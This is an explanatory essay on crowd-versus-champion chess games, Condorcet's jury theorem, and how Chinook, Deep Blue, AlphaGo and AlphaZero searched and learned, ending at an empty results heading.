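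Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, all aged between 14 and 19, were the World's coaches. Each independently recommended a move, and the website published their recommendations with Kasparov's latest move. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only these recommendations. The other voters met on a public forum, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

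Krush, who was 15 and the US women's champion, was the only coach who worked closely with the forum. She collected its analysis in a tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so that people didn't waste time on ideas already refuted. She also exchanged analysis with grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess), including Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship during the game. In Krush and Regan (1999), *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, she credits Khalifman with the World's 18th move and a forum member known as "Yasha" with its 26th. The other three coaches opposed the 26th move, which won the vote by 42.61 per cent to 42.14. If 5,000 people voted, the margin was about 24 votes.

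On move 10, Krush had proposed a queen move that nobody had played in that position, and Kasparov called it an important contribution to chess. From then until move 50, the World always played what she recommended, as Michael Nielsen points out in an essay on the game. A commenter on the essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush. By the Elo formula, he would then score 85 to 91 points in 100 ordinary games against her. But computer tables that give the result with best play for every position with up to seven pieces have since shown that the game was still a draw after 50 moves.

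Nielsen concluded that the World became stronger than any of its members. The same commenter replied that a few experts did the work and the crowd followed them, so the average voter's strength was irrelevant. He added that a day per move narrows the gap between players, because they can consult books and try out moves on a board instead of calculating in their heads. He would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters, analysing together, to beat Kasparov. Nielsen answered that many people had made small contributions through Krush. Yasha's move is a good example, but a core of 10 to 20 analysts is still closer in size to a project team than to a crowd of 58,000. The other voters mattered mainly because the analysts had to persuade them.

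### How the World lost

By move 51 each side had a queen, and only three pawns were left. Krush and most of the forum wanted to move the World's king into the corner. A pawn move that Pähtz recommended won instead, by 39 per cent to 34, and someone soon claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft said this was impossible. Two moves later a forum member, Martin Sims, cast 5 per cent of all the votes himself, for a move that gave away the queen, to show that rigging was possible. The margin at move 51 was also about 5 points, so one cheat could have decided that vote, although nobody proved that anyone did.

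On move 52 the forum again agreed on a king move that Krush recommended. Two other coaches preferred a different move, the game's moderator gave them some support, and their move narrowly won the vote. After these two votes the World could still draw in theory, but the draw had become harder to find.

Krush made the decisive mistake on move 54, when she and others on the forum recommended giving up a pawn to make the queen more active, and the voters agreed. In *End of The World*, the grandmaster Luke McShane (2024) notes that, according to modern computers, moving the queen to the centre of the board would have drawn the game. Bacrot had recommended that move, but nobody could prove at the time that it was right, much as students who knew the right answer on a geography test could not prove it to their partners.

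On move 58 an email failure delayed the notice of Kasparov's move to Krush, and her recommendation missed the deadline. The World voted by 49 per cent to 44 for a queen move that the forum already knew would lose. Many participants blamed the email for the defeat. In *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, Kenneth Regan (1999) at first argued that Krush's move would have drawn, and found errors in Kasparov's published analysis, which claimed a win. But in November Peter Karrer, a Swiss programmer who had worked through every position of this type by computer, found two winning methods for White that everyone had missed. Krush's move would therefore also have lost, though more slowly.

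In the next vote, the team chose another queen sacrifice as a way of resigning. Microsoft threw out the result because of ballot stuffing but added an option to resign to the following vote. Only 28 per cent chose to resign then, so the game continued until move 62, when 51 per cent did.

The voters overruled their own side's best analysis on moves 51, 52 and 58, which is a clear example of process loss. On move 54 they followed that analysis, and it was wrong. Better voting rules could have prevented the mistakes on the other three moves, but not the one on move 54.

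### Anand, Carlsen and larger crowds

Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat 68,969 people on Chess.com in the autumn of 2024, as NathanielGreen reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*. The game lasted only 24 moves. McShane traces the defeat to move 14, when the World captured a pawn with its queen. The move understandably appealed to voters because it also protected one of the World's pawns and attacked one of Anand's, but it allowed Anand a crushing attack on the World's king. Anand had also chosen a murky opening with many ways to go wrong.

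In the spring of 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, could only draw against more than 143,000 people on the same site. The organisers had shuffled the pieces on the back row, which makes opening books useless. The crowd had 24 hours for each move, five coaches and a forum that collected more than 30,000 comments. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that participants cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, an average of about 16,000 a move, or roughly one participant in nine.

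On move 5, the World nearly voted for a bishop move that would have lost a piece. The move seemed to pin Carlsen's knight against the queen behind it, but the knight could still capture. The bishop move received 35 per cent of the vote and lost to a sound move by only 700 votes. Chess.com's *Magnus Vs. The World Update* describes how it led the voting at first, until a large effort on the team's forum turned people against it. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, told TarjeiJS that the discussion later became more organised. Participants warned each other about moves that might lose the game and agreed in advance on answers to Carlsen's likely replies. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better early on and then got no further chances.

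A still larger crowd did worse against a weaker player. Levy Rozman, an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, checkmated 225,000 people in 41 moves, as TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*. The crowd cast 988,000 votes, or about 24,000 a move.

### Computers on both sides

Both sides used chess engines in the Kasparov game, so it did not measure human skill alone. Forum members formed a Computer Chess Team and set up services to evaluate endgames. Kasparov used the program Deep Junior and consulted other strong players. He also read the World's public forum, so he knew a lot about his opponents' plans. Marko and Haworth list the lack of published rules among the organisers' failings.

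Krush credits the engines of 1999 with one of the best defensive ideas in a variation that Kasparov avoided, but they were unreliable in the queen endgame. When she later gave the position at move 52 to several programs, they tended to favour the king move that the forum had opposed.

The reports by RFE/RL on Karpov's game, McShane on Anand's and TarjeiJS on Carlsen's do not mention a rule about engines. The 35 per cent of voters who chose the bishop move against Carlsen were not following an engine, since any engine would immediately show that the move loses a piece. Some of the other voters may have been, and a ban would be hard to enforce on people who vote from home.

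In 2006, the website Chessgames began a series of games for its members. Both sides could use computers, according to a user's comment on the site's page *The World*. Those games come closer to testing people working with computers, whereas Carlsen's opponents seem to have relied at least partly on their own judgement.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet gave the best-known argument for trusting large votes in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each voter is right with probability p, and that the voters decide independently. A majority of three is right if all three voters are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together that makes

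P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, a majority of three voters is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, slightly better than a single voter. If p is 0.4, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse than a single voter. Adding voters strengthens both effects. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time if p is 0.6, and about 2 per cent of the time if p is 0.4. With 5,001 voters, even a p of 0.51 gives the majority a 92 per cent chance of being right.

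A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves rather than two, which can help a crowd because people who vote for silly moves tend to choose different ones, as the commenter under Nielsen's essay observed. If half of 5,000 voters pick a move at random, each of the 30 moves gets about 83 of their votes. If the other half divide equally between two sensible moves, those two get another 1,250 votes each and are far ahead. On one move against Kasparov, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves, and they did no harm.

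A crowd can choose the wrong move when many voters make the same mistake. When there are more than two options, a large group voting independently finds the right move if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. On move 5 against Carlsen, voters were only slightly more likely to choose the right move than the most popular wrong one.

A crowd can also choose a poor move when its strong players split their votes between better ones. Polhill (1996), in a humorous column called *Chess*, supposes that the strong players who voted against Karpov split between two good fifth moves, while the weaker players all voted for a dull third one. Polhill was only guessing at the votes, but if 60 per cent of voters divide equally between two good moves, each gets 30 per cent and loses to a poor move with 40 per cent.

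Shared advice breaks the assumption of independence. If 5,000 people all copy a coach who is right 60 per cent of the time, the crowd is also right 60 per cent of the time, and adding voters doesn't change that. In the Kasparov game, most voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, so the number of independent opinions behind a vote was much closer to four than to 5,000. More independence would probably have made the crowd play worse, though, because most voters were amateurs who needed advice to have a reasonable chance of being right on difficult moves. In the Carlsen game, people's first impressions favoured a blunder, and discussion corrected them. But a crowd that has learned to trust one adviser will also follow that adviser into a mistake, as the World did on move 54.

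The theorem also concerns a single decision, while a chess game consists of many, and one bad mistake can lose it. A crowd that avoids a losing move 98 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 moves without one (0.98⁵⁰). Voters who decide one move at a time can also start one plan and then switch to another. Pähtz's plan at move 52 against Kasparov required two king moves. The World played the first, then voted to move the king somewhere else on the next turn. Regan thought her plan was too slow in any case, but a single player would at least have had to choose one plan or the other.

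### Organisation and numbers

The table lists some of these games by the size of the crowd. Arno Nickel, one of the opponents, is a grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move.

| Opponent | Size of the crowd | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Karpov, 1996 | About 250 voters per move | Lost in 32 moves |
| Nickel, 2006–2007 | More than 2,500 members of Chessgames | Won in 41 moves |
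| Kasparov, 1999 | More than 58,000 voters | Lost in 62 moves |
| Anand, 2024 | 68,969 participants | Lost in 24 moves |
| Carlsen, 2025 | More than 143,000 participants | Drew in 32 moves |
| Rozman | 225,000 participants | Lost in 41 moves |

Larger crowds did not do consistently better, and the only crowd in the table that won was one of the smallest. Time to think mattered, since Karpov's opponents had only ten minutes a move, but it was not enough to ensure a good result. According to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, Anand's game took 29 days. His opponents had more than a day for each pair of moves and still lost in few moves.

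The best evidence that organisation helps a crowd comes from the website Chessgames. *The World* lists 26 crowd games from 1996 to 2014, of which the crowds won nine, drew nine and lost eight. Ten of these belong to the site's own series, in which members collaborated for months and sometimes for more than a year. They won six and drew four. In the other 16 games, the crowds won three, drew five and lost eight. Organisation is not the only possible explanation for the difference. The Chessgames members could use engines, and none of their opponents had been world champion in ordinary chess, while crowds in the other games faced Kasparov, Karpov, Carlsen and Anand.

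The same champion has also had different results against "the World". Anand drew with one crowd in 2012 and beat another decisively in 2024. Carlsen drew with readers of a Norwegian online newspaper in 2002, at age 11, beat other crowds in 2010 and 2012, and drew again in 2025 as the world's top-ranked player. The World is a different set of people each time, with different advisers, rules and tools, which could explain why Carlsen did no better at 34 than at 11. Anyone who claims that a machine plays chess better than all humans combined therefore has to specify how the humans would choose their moves.

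These crowds played too few games to be rated reliably. The Chessgames members scored eight points out of ten, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points over their opponents, but with only ten games the true lead could easily be 100 or 500. The crowds that met Karpov, Kasparov and Rozman played one game each, and a single result is compatible with a very wide range of strengths. No one varied the conditions one at a time, either. A proper test would randomly assign volunteers to crowds of different sizes, let some crowds only vote and others share their analysis as Krush's forum did, and have every crowd play many games against the same opponent.

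Even that would not measure the best that people can do together at chess, because the strongest human team in 1999 would have included Kasparov, who was playing against the crowd.

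## Chinook and Deep Blue against the world champions

Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's chess machine Deep Blue two years before he beat the World. A checkers (draughts) program called Chinook had already won a world title in 1994. Each program played one game extremely well and could do nothing else. Several leading researchers had expected that a machine that played this well would need to be intelligent in other ways too, or that its builders would first have to find out how people think.

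### What people expected from chess

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested trying two starting points for building machines that could compete with people intellectually: an abstract activity such as chess, and teaching a machine to understand and speak English. Soon afterwards he worked through a chess program by hand because he had no computer to run it on, and the program lost to a weak player. His chapter *Digital computers applied to games* appeared in 1953.

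The mathematician Claude Shannon gave fuller reasons for choosing chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He explained that the game has exact rules and a definite goal, is neither trivial nor too difficult, and suits digital computers. People also generally believe that playing it well requires thinking, so a successful program would force us either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept" of thinking. Shannon hoped that the solution would also help with other problems, such as building machines that translate languages, orchestrate melodies and make logical deductions.

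Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, suggested in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. A year earlier, Simon had forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. But in 1968, according to the University of Alberta, the former Scottish chess champion David Levy bet four professors of artificial intelligence that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet.

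In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that could, he wrote, would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they preferred to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage, which Hofstadter labelled a speculation, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

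Hofstadter guessed what else the program would be able to do, while Newell, Shaw and Simon guessed what its builders would have to understand, so either guess could be wrong even if the other was right.

### How a program searches a game tree

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such lines, since a player typically has 30 legal moves and a game lasts about 40 moves on each side. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program has to stop long before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead.

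It does this with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. Shannon's illustrative formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, such as having no friendly pawns beside it, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. Suppose that White has a rook, four pawns (one of them weak) and 20 legal moves, while Black has a knight, five sound pawns and 15 legal moves. The evaluation is

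(5 − 3) + (4 − 5) − 0.5 + 0.1 × (20 − 15) = 1,

so White's advantage is worth about one pawn.

The program then looks ahead, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The table uses made-up evaluations that give the same results.

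| White's move | Evaluations after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +2 | +1 |
| B | −7, +5, +3 | −7 |
| C | −6, +8, 0 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum in its row. White should choose A, which has the highest minimum, even though C could lead to +8, the best outcome in the table, if Black blundered. This procedure is called minimax. For a deeper search, the program starts from the last positions and works back to the present one, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

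Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer by evaluating fewer positions. Once the program has calculated that A is worth +1, it turns to B and finds that the first reply gives −7. B can then be worth at most −7, whatever the other two replies lead to, so the program skips them. It drops C after the first reply in the same way, and has evaluated five positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it examined B first, then C, then A, it would evaluate all nine positions, which is why chess programs try promising moves, such as captures, before others.

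Alpha-beta saves far more work in a larger tree. With 30 moves in each position, looking six ply ahead (a ply is one move by one side) leads to 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta needs to examine just under 54,000 of them, about twice the square root of the total. A program can therefore search up to about twice as deep with the same amount of computing. Several people invented the method independently, including John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name.

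Shannon also saw that evaluations can mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead for one ply. Programs therefore keep searching captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet. They still miss anything that would happen after the point where they stop.

Early programmers mostly tried to imitate people by examining only the moves that looked important. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, this approach remained the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers allowed programs that examined every move to overtake it. Chinook and Deep Blue both searched fully to a certain depth and then followed selected lines further.

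### Chinook against Marion Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. Their main opponent, Marion Tinsley, was a mathematics professor who had dominated checkers since the 1950s. In the obituary *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counted seven losses in the thousands of games Tinsley played over the last 45 years of his life. Two of the seven were to Chinook.

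Chinook came second to Tinsley in the 1990 US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. The American and English federations refused to approve the match. Tinsley, who had grown bored with human opponents, gave up his title and signed a contract to play anyway. The embarrassed federations then created a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won the match, held in London in August 1992, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. One of his wins came when Chinook forfeited a game it could have drawn.

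They met again in Boston in August 1994. After six draws Tinsley resigned the match because of poor health. Doctors found cancer a week later, and he died the following April. Chinook became champion without beating him in a match, and nobody can say which was better in 1994. There is clearer evidence that Chinook was stronger than everyone else. It lost only one of 152 games against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995. When it retired in 1997, it was rated 200 points above the best living player, a lead that predicts about 76 points from 100 games.

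Tinsley and Chinook chose their moves in very different ways. Just after Chinook made its tenth move in a 1990 game, Tinsley told Schaeffer that he would regret it. The program was searching 20 moves ahead, and its evaluation showed an advantage. Tinsley won, and later wrote that he had seen to the end of the game by move 11. According to Schaeffer, Chinook would have needed to search 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost. He attributed Tinsley's judgement to experience, since Tinsley had studied the game intensely and could recall games he had played in the 1940s.

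Chinook made up for its lack of such judgement partly with endgame databases, which record whether each position with only a few pieces left is a win, a loss or a draw. In 1994 they covered 148 billion positions. When the search reached one of these, the program used the exact result instead of an estimate.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) later used the databases to help prove that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

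The team worked from both ends of the game. A position with a single piece is a win for the side that owns it. Once a computer has stored those results, it can work out all positions with two pieces, then three, and so on, because every line of play either leads to a position with a known result or repeats itself, which is a draw. The team continued up to ten pieces, or 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions with stored results.

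The forward search could skip most of the game's positions. A proof that Black can avoid losing needs only one adequate move in each position where Black is to play, but it must answer every possible move by White. The same applies with the colours reversed. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ of them, or about one in five million.

For this one game, the comparison with combined human intelligence has an exact answer, however people organise themselves. If all eight billion people worked together for as long as they liked, they could not beat a program that follows the proof, but they could draw with it if they made no mistakes.

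A program that never loses may not score best against people. Schaeffer and colleagues note that when an opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how to win. Before the 1994 match, the team had changed Chinook so that it chose draws in which a person was more likely to go wrong. In a test match that April, it won three games against Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, after announcing all three as draws.

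### Backgammon and Othello

Programs also challenged world champions at two other board games in this period:

- 1979: BKG 9.8 beat the backgammon champion Luigi Villa by seven points to one. Its author, Hans Berliner, concluded afterwards that Villa had played better. Backgammon uses dice, and the match lasted only five games.
- 1997: Logistello beat the Othello champion Takeshi Murakami by six games to none.
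- 1998: TD-Gammon, which had learned backgammon by playing about 1.5 million games against itself, lost to the champion Malcolm Davis by eight points over 100 games. Later analysis suggested that the program had played better except for one terrible blunder.

In both backgammon matches, the winner was probably not the better player.

### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue grew out of a project by students at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 their machine Deep Thought became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, but Kasparov beat it easily in two games the next year. IBM hired part of the team. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the two versions of the machine that later played Kasparov.

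| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions searched per second | 50 to 100 million | 126 million on average, 330 million at most |
| Features in the evaluation function | About 6,400 | About 8,000 |
| Deep Blue's result against Kasparov | Lost 2–4 | Won 3.5–2.5 |

Deep Blue could examine 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in the three minutes it normally spent on a move. Plain minimax, with 30 moves per position, would reach a depth of seven ply after examining that many positions. Alpha-beta and related methods let Deep Blue search all moves to an average depth of about 12 ply in the same time, and follow forcing lines much deeper.

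Speed was essential to Deep Blue, but it doesn't fully explain the improvement between the two matches. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a sceptical article of the time, stressed how far the builders had gone to exploit speed. But Campbell and colleagues judged after the 1996 defeat that the search was good enough, and spent most of the following year on the evaluation function. Many of the new features addressed particular weaknesses that Kasparov or the team's consultant, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, had exposed. One of these features concerned rooks, which are usually worth more on a column with no pawns in their way. The new function also gave a rook about half of that bonus if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn and so clear the column. The team considered this feature critical in the second game of 1997.

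People set nearly all the weights by hand. Benjamin and three other grandmasters also prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games nudged the machine towards moves that strong players had chosen. Kasparov was therefore playing a machine that contained a good deal of other people's chess knowledge. He had studied other grandmasters' games too, as every champion does, but he had to remember what he had learned and apply it at the board.

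### The 1997 match

Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws, and he lost the sixth in 19 moves.

The second game caused most of the dispute. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that Deep Blue passed up a queen move that would have won material and played a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find such a move. Yet after he resigned, people analysing the game on the internet found that he could apparently have forced a draw by checking Deep Blue's king endlessly. He could not understand how one machine could find the bishop move and miss the draw, and he suggested that a human had intervened.

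Schaeffer and Plaat offer a simpler explanation for why Deep Blue looked to Kasparov like two different players. The program spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, and in that time its search showed that the queen move would give Kasparov good compensation for the lost material and the bishop move would not. It missed the draw because the draw was a few ply too deep for its search.

Kasparov suspected human involvement because Deep Blue played too well. In the 19th century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be hiding inside a famous chess-playing automaton because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would always win. There was a person inside, but Shannon pointed out that Poe's argument was wrong, since a machine that always wins is much harder to build than one that sometimes wins.

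Kasparov also complained of a hostile environment, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. He did face one real difficulty, because the IBM team had prepared in secret and he knew little about the new machine, while his own games were public. Nobody has produced evidence of cheating. But IBM retired Deep Blue without a rematch, and in 1999 Kasparov was still shouting "Machine cannot beat me!" at an interviewer, as the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* recounts.

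Accounts of the last game also differ. Kasparov's seventh move allowed a strong knight sacrifice. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had accidentally played two familiar moves in the wrong order. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew about the sacrifice but assumed Deep Blue's opening book didn't cover his move. If the book did cover it, people had chosen the decisive sacrifice before the game began.

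Even without these disputes, six games would be weak evidence of who was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match, and only 23 per cent of such matches end level. Kasparov scored 6.5 points to Deep Blue's 5.5 over both matches, although the 1997 machine was clearly better than its predecessor.

The uncertainty did not last long. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, found while preparing for a match against the program Fritz that it played better on a laptop than Deep Blue had. Kasparov later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that he would have liked his chances in a rematch, but that it was already clear computers would overtake people at chess.

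### What the victory refuted

Hofstadter's guess was wrong. A single program that beats champions without general intelligence is enough to disprove it, and Deep Blue was such a program. Davis reached this verdict even before the 1997 match. Deep Blue could not discuss poetry, and it also could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.)

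These questions may be unfair to a machine that could not use language, but the bishop question also shows how narrowly Deep Blue could use a fact about chess. Its evaluation function contained a feature for positions in which the two sides have bishops on opposite colours, because such endgames are often drawn. Its predecessor's chips had lacked this feature, and the engineers had patched it in with software. They understood why it mattered and could have used the same fact to solve a chess puzzle or teach a child, while Deep Blue could use it only to adjust a score.

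Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the games, work out where the machine was weak and change his approach. The 1997 result doesn't contradict this, because Deep Blue's engineers, not the program, had studied the lost games and decided how to improve it.

Newell, Shaw and Simon's expectation fared no better. By one rough estimate, Kasparov considered about 360 positions in three minutes, while Deep Blue considered 23 billion. He could compete only because he chose extremely well which positions to think about, and Deep Blue's success does not explain how he chose them. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter says we learn nothing from Deep Blue about how we play chess. That is fair, but Deep Blue's victory established that there is more than one way to play champion-level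 chess, which nobody had known for certain.

Shannon's hope that work on chess would help solve other problems was partly fulfilled. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, search techniques of this kind have helped with optimisation, planning and bioinformatics. Good machine translation came instead from programs that learned from large amounts of text. McCarthy, as quoted by Chess Programming Wiki, attributed this to chess programs' reliance on the limited number of moves worth considering. A translator choosing the next word has thousands of options, and no rule like checkmate determines whether the result is right.

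### The argument over moving goalposts

Some people see a pattern in these reactions. Whenever a machine does something that was supposed to need intelligence, critics decide that the task never needed it. De Programmatica Ipsum's *Douglas Hofstadter* complains about definitions of artificial intelligence as whatever computers do that people don't yet understand. Under such a definition no success could count, because engineers usually understand a method by the time it works. Shannon had foreseen in 1950 that people would have to either accept that machines could think or restrict their concept of thinking, and after Deep Blue's win in 1997 most people restricted the concept.

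People other than AI's critics also played down Deep Blue's victory. Schaeffer and Plaat, who spent their careers on game-playing programs, called it a milestone but said it was small compared with the difficulty of important real-world problems. Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock.

The usual defence is that chess was a bad test from the start. Abilities that go together in people need not go together in a machine, as the pocket calculator shows. It was natural to assume that a machine would need general capability to play chess brilliantly, because people who do so can also hold a conversation, learn a new game and find their way home. Shannon's reasons for choosing chess also made it a worse test. Its exact rules, definite goal and limited number of moves suited it to a computer, but they also allowed a computer to solve it by search without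 being able to do much else.

This defence is convincing for Deep Blue because it rests on the engineers' description as well as the victory, and that description showed that the machine could only choose chess moves. Critics are moving the goalposts if they dismiss a success without being able to point to such a limitation, or if they name a new test only after a machine has passed the old one and cannot say why the new one is better.

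Many researchers turned next to Go, which has far more possible moves than chess. The methods behind Deep Blue had not worked well on it. But Go is also a board game with exact rules and a clear winner, so it had much the same weakness as a test of general capability.

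## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: one learning method for several games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero used a single method to learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and started learning each one knowing only the rules. Deep Blue's chess knowledge would have been useless for Go, so AlphaZero is a better test of whether excellence at a game is evidence of general capability.

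### Why Deep Blue's kind of search failed at Go

Searching ahead and evaluating positions, the two parts of Deep Blue's method, are both much harder in Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and 150 moves in a game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess.

With 30 moves in each position and ideal move ordering, an alpha-beta search 12 ply deep examines about 1.5 billion positions, which would have taken Deep Blue about 12 seconds. With 250 moves in each position, a search to the same depth examines about 490 trillion positions, which would have taken Deep Blue 45 days for a single move.

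Faster computers would have helped Go programs search more positions, but not evaluate them. A chess program can begin by counting pieces, because a player who has lost a queen is usually losing. Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives can depend on stones on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules of thumb that worked well for Go.

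The best Go programs before AlphaGo estimated who was ahead without such rules. They played a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and used the share of wins as the estimate. Monte Carlo tree search improves on this by more often examining the moves that have done best so far. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. Each network is a program containing millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win.

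Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an internet server. It learned to predict the human expert's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best previous program. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. It won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, without looking ahead.

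The value network at first memorised the results of the human games instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could recognise the game. The team solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each.

During a game, AlphaGo repeated four steps for as long as its thinking time allowed:

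1. Starting from the current position, it followed the most promising moves until it reached a position it had not yet examined.
2. The policy network gave each legal move in that position a probability.
3. AlphaGo estimated who would win from there, by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout.
4. It added this estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

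The most promising move was the one whose average result plus a bonus was highest. In simplified form, the bonus is P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.45 after five tries, so its sum is 0.45 + 0.6/6 = 0.55. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and an average result of 0.50 after one try, so its sum is 0.50 + 0.2/2 = 0.60. The search tries B next, although the policy network gave A a higher probability. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

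The policy network reduced the number of moves to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead the search had to look. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

Lee Sedol, a much stronger opponent, won only the fourth of his five games against AlphaGo. The score by itself was weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player, since a player has a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four games out of five against an equal. But in *AlphaZero* (2018), a Google DeepMind article by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, Lee says he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until its 37th move in the second game convinced him that it was creative.

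AlphaGo learned partly from human games, so some of its skill, like some of Deep Blue's, came from human players. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero then left out the features that suited only Go, such as using the board's symmetry to turn one training position into eight.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs. One is a set of probabilities p for the possible moves, and the other is v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network starts with random numbers, so its first games are random too. Training then repeats three steps:

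1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations like AlphaGo's, but without playouts. The share of simulations that try each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
2. **Self-play.** The program picks a move at random according to π, plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and records the result z as −1, 0 or 1.
3. **Network update.** Training adjusts the network's numbers so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The next games use the updated network.

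The update makes the following quantity smaller, where the sum runs over all moves (a further small term keeps the network's numbers from growing too large):

(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and predicts a result of 0.2. The search tries the moves 200, 560 and 40 times, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If the player goes on to win, z is 1 and the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is 1.10, and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if p matched π. The network should therefore have given the second move a higher probability and predicted a higher result.

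The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search needed 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better suggestions. Training also needs the results of the games, because without them the network and the search could converge on bad moves.

AlphaZero also uses its estimates differently from Deep Blue. Deep Blue's minimax search takes the highest or lowest value at every step, so one badly wrong evaluation can determine the choice of move. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, and their errors tend to cancel out. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this is why a neural network, which can make odd mistakes, works well with Monte Carlo tree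 search.

### Results in chess, shogi and Go

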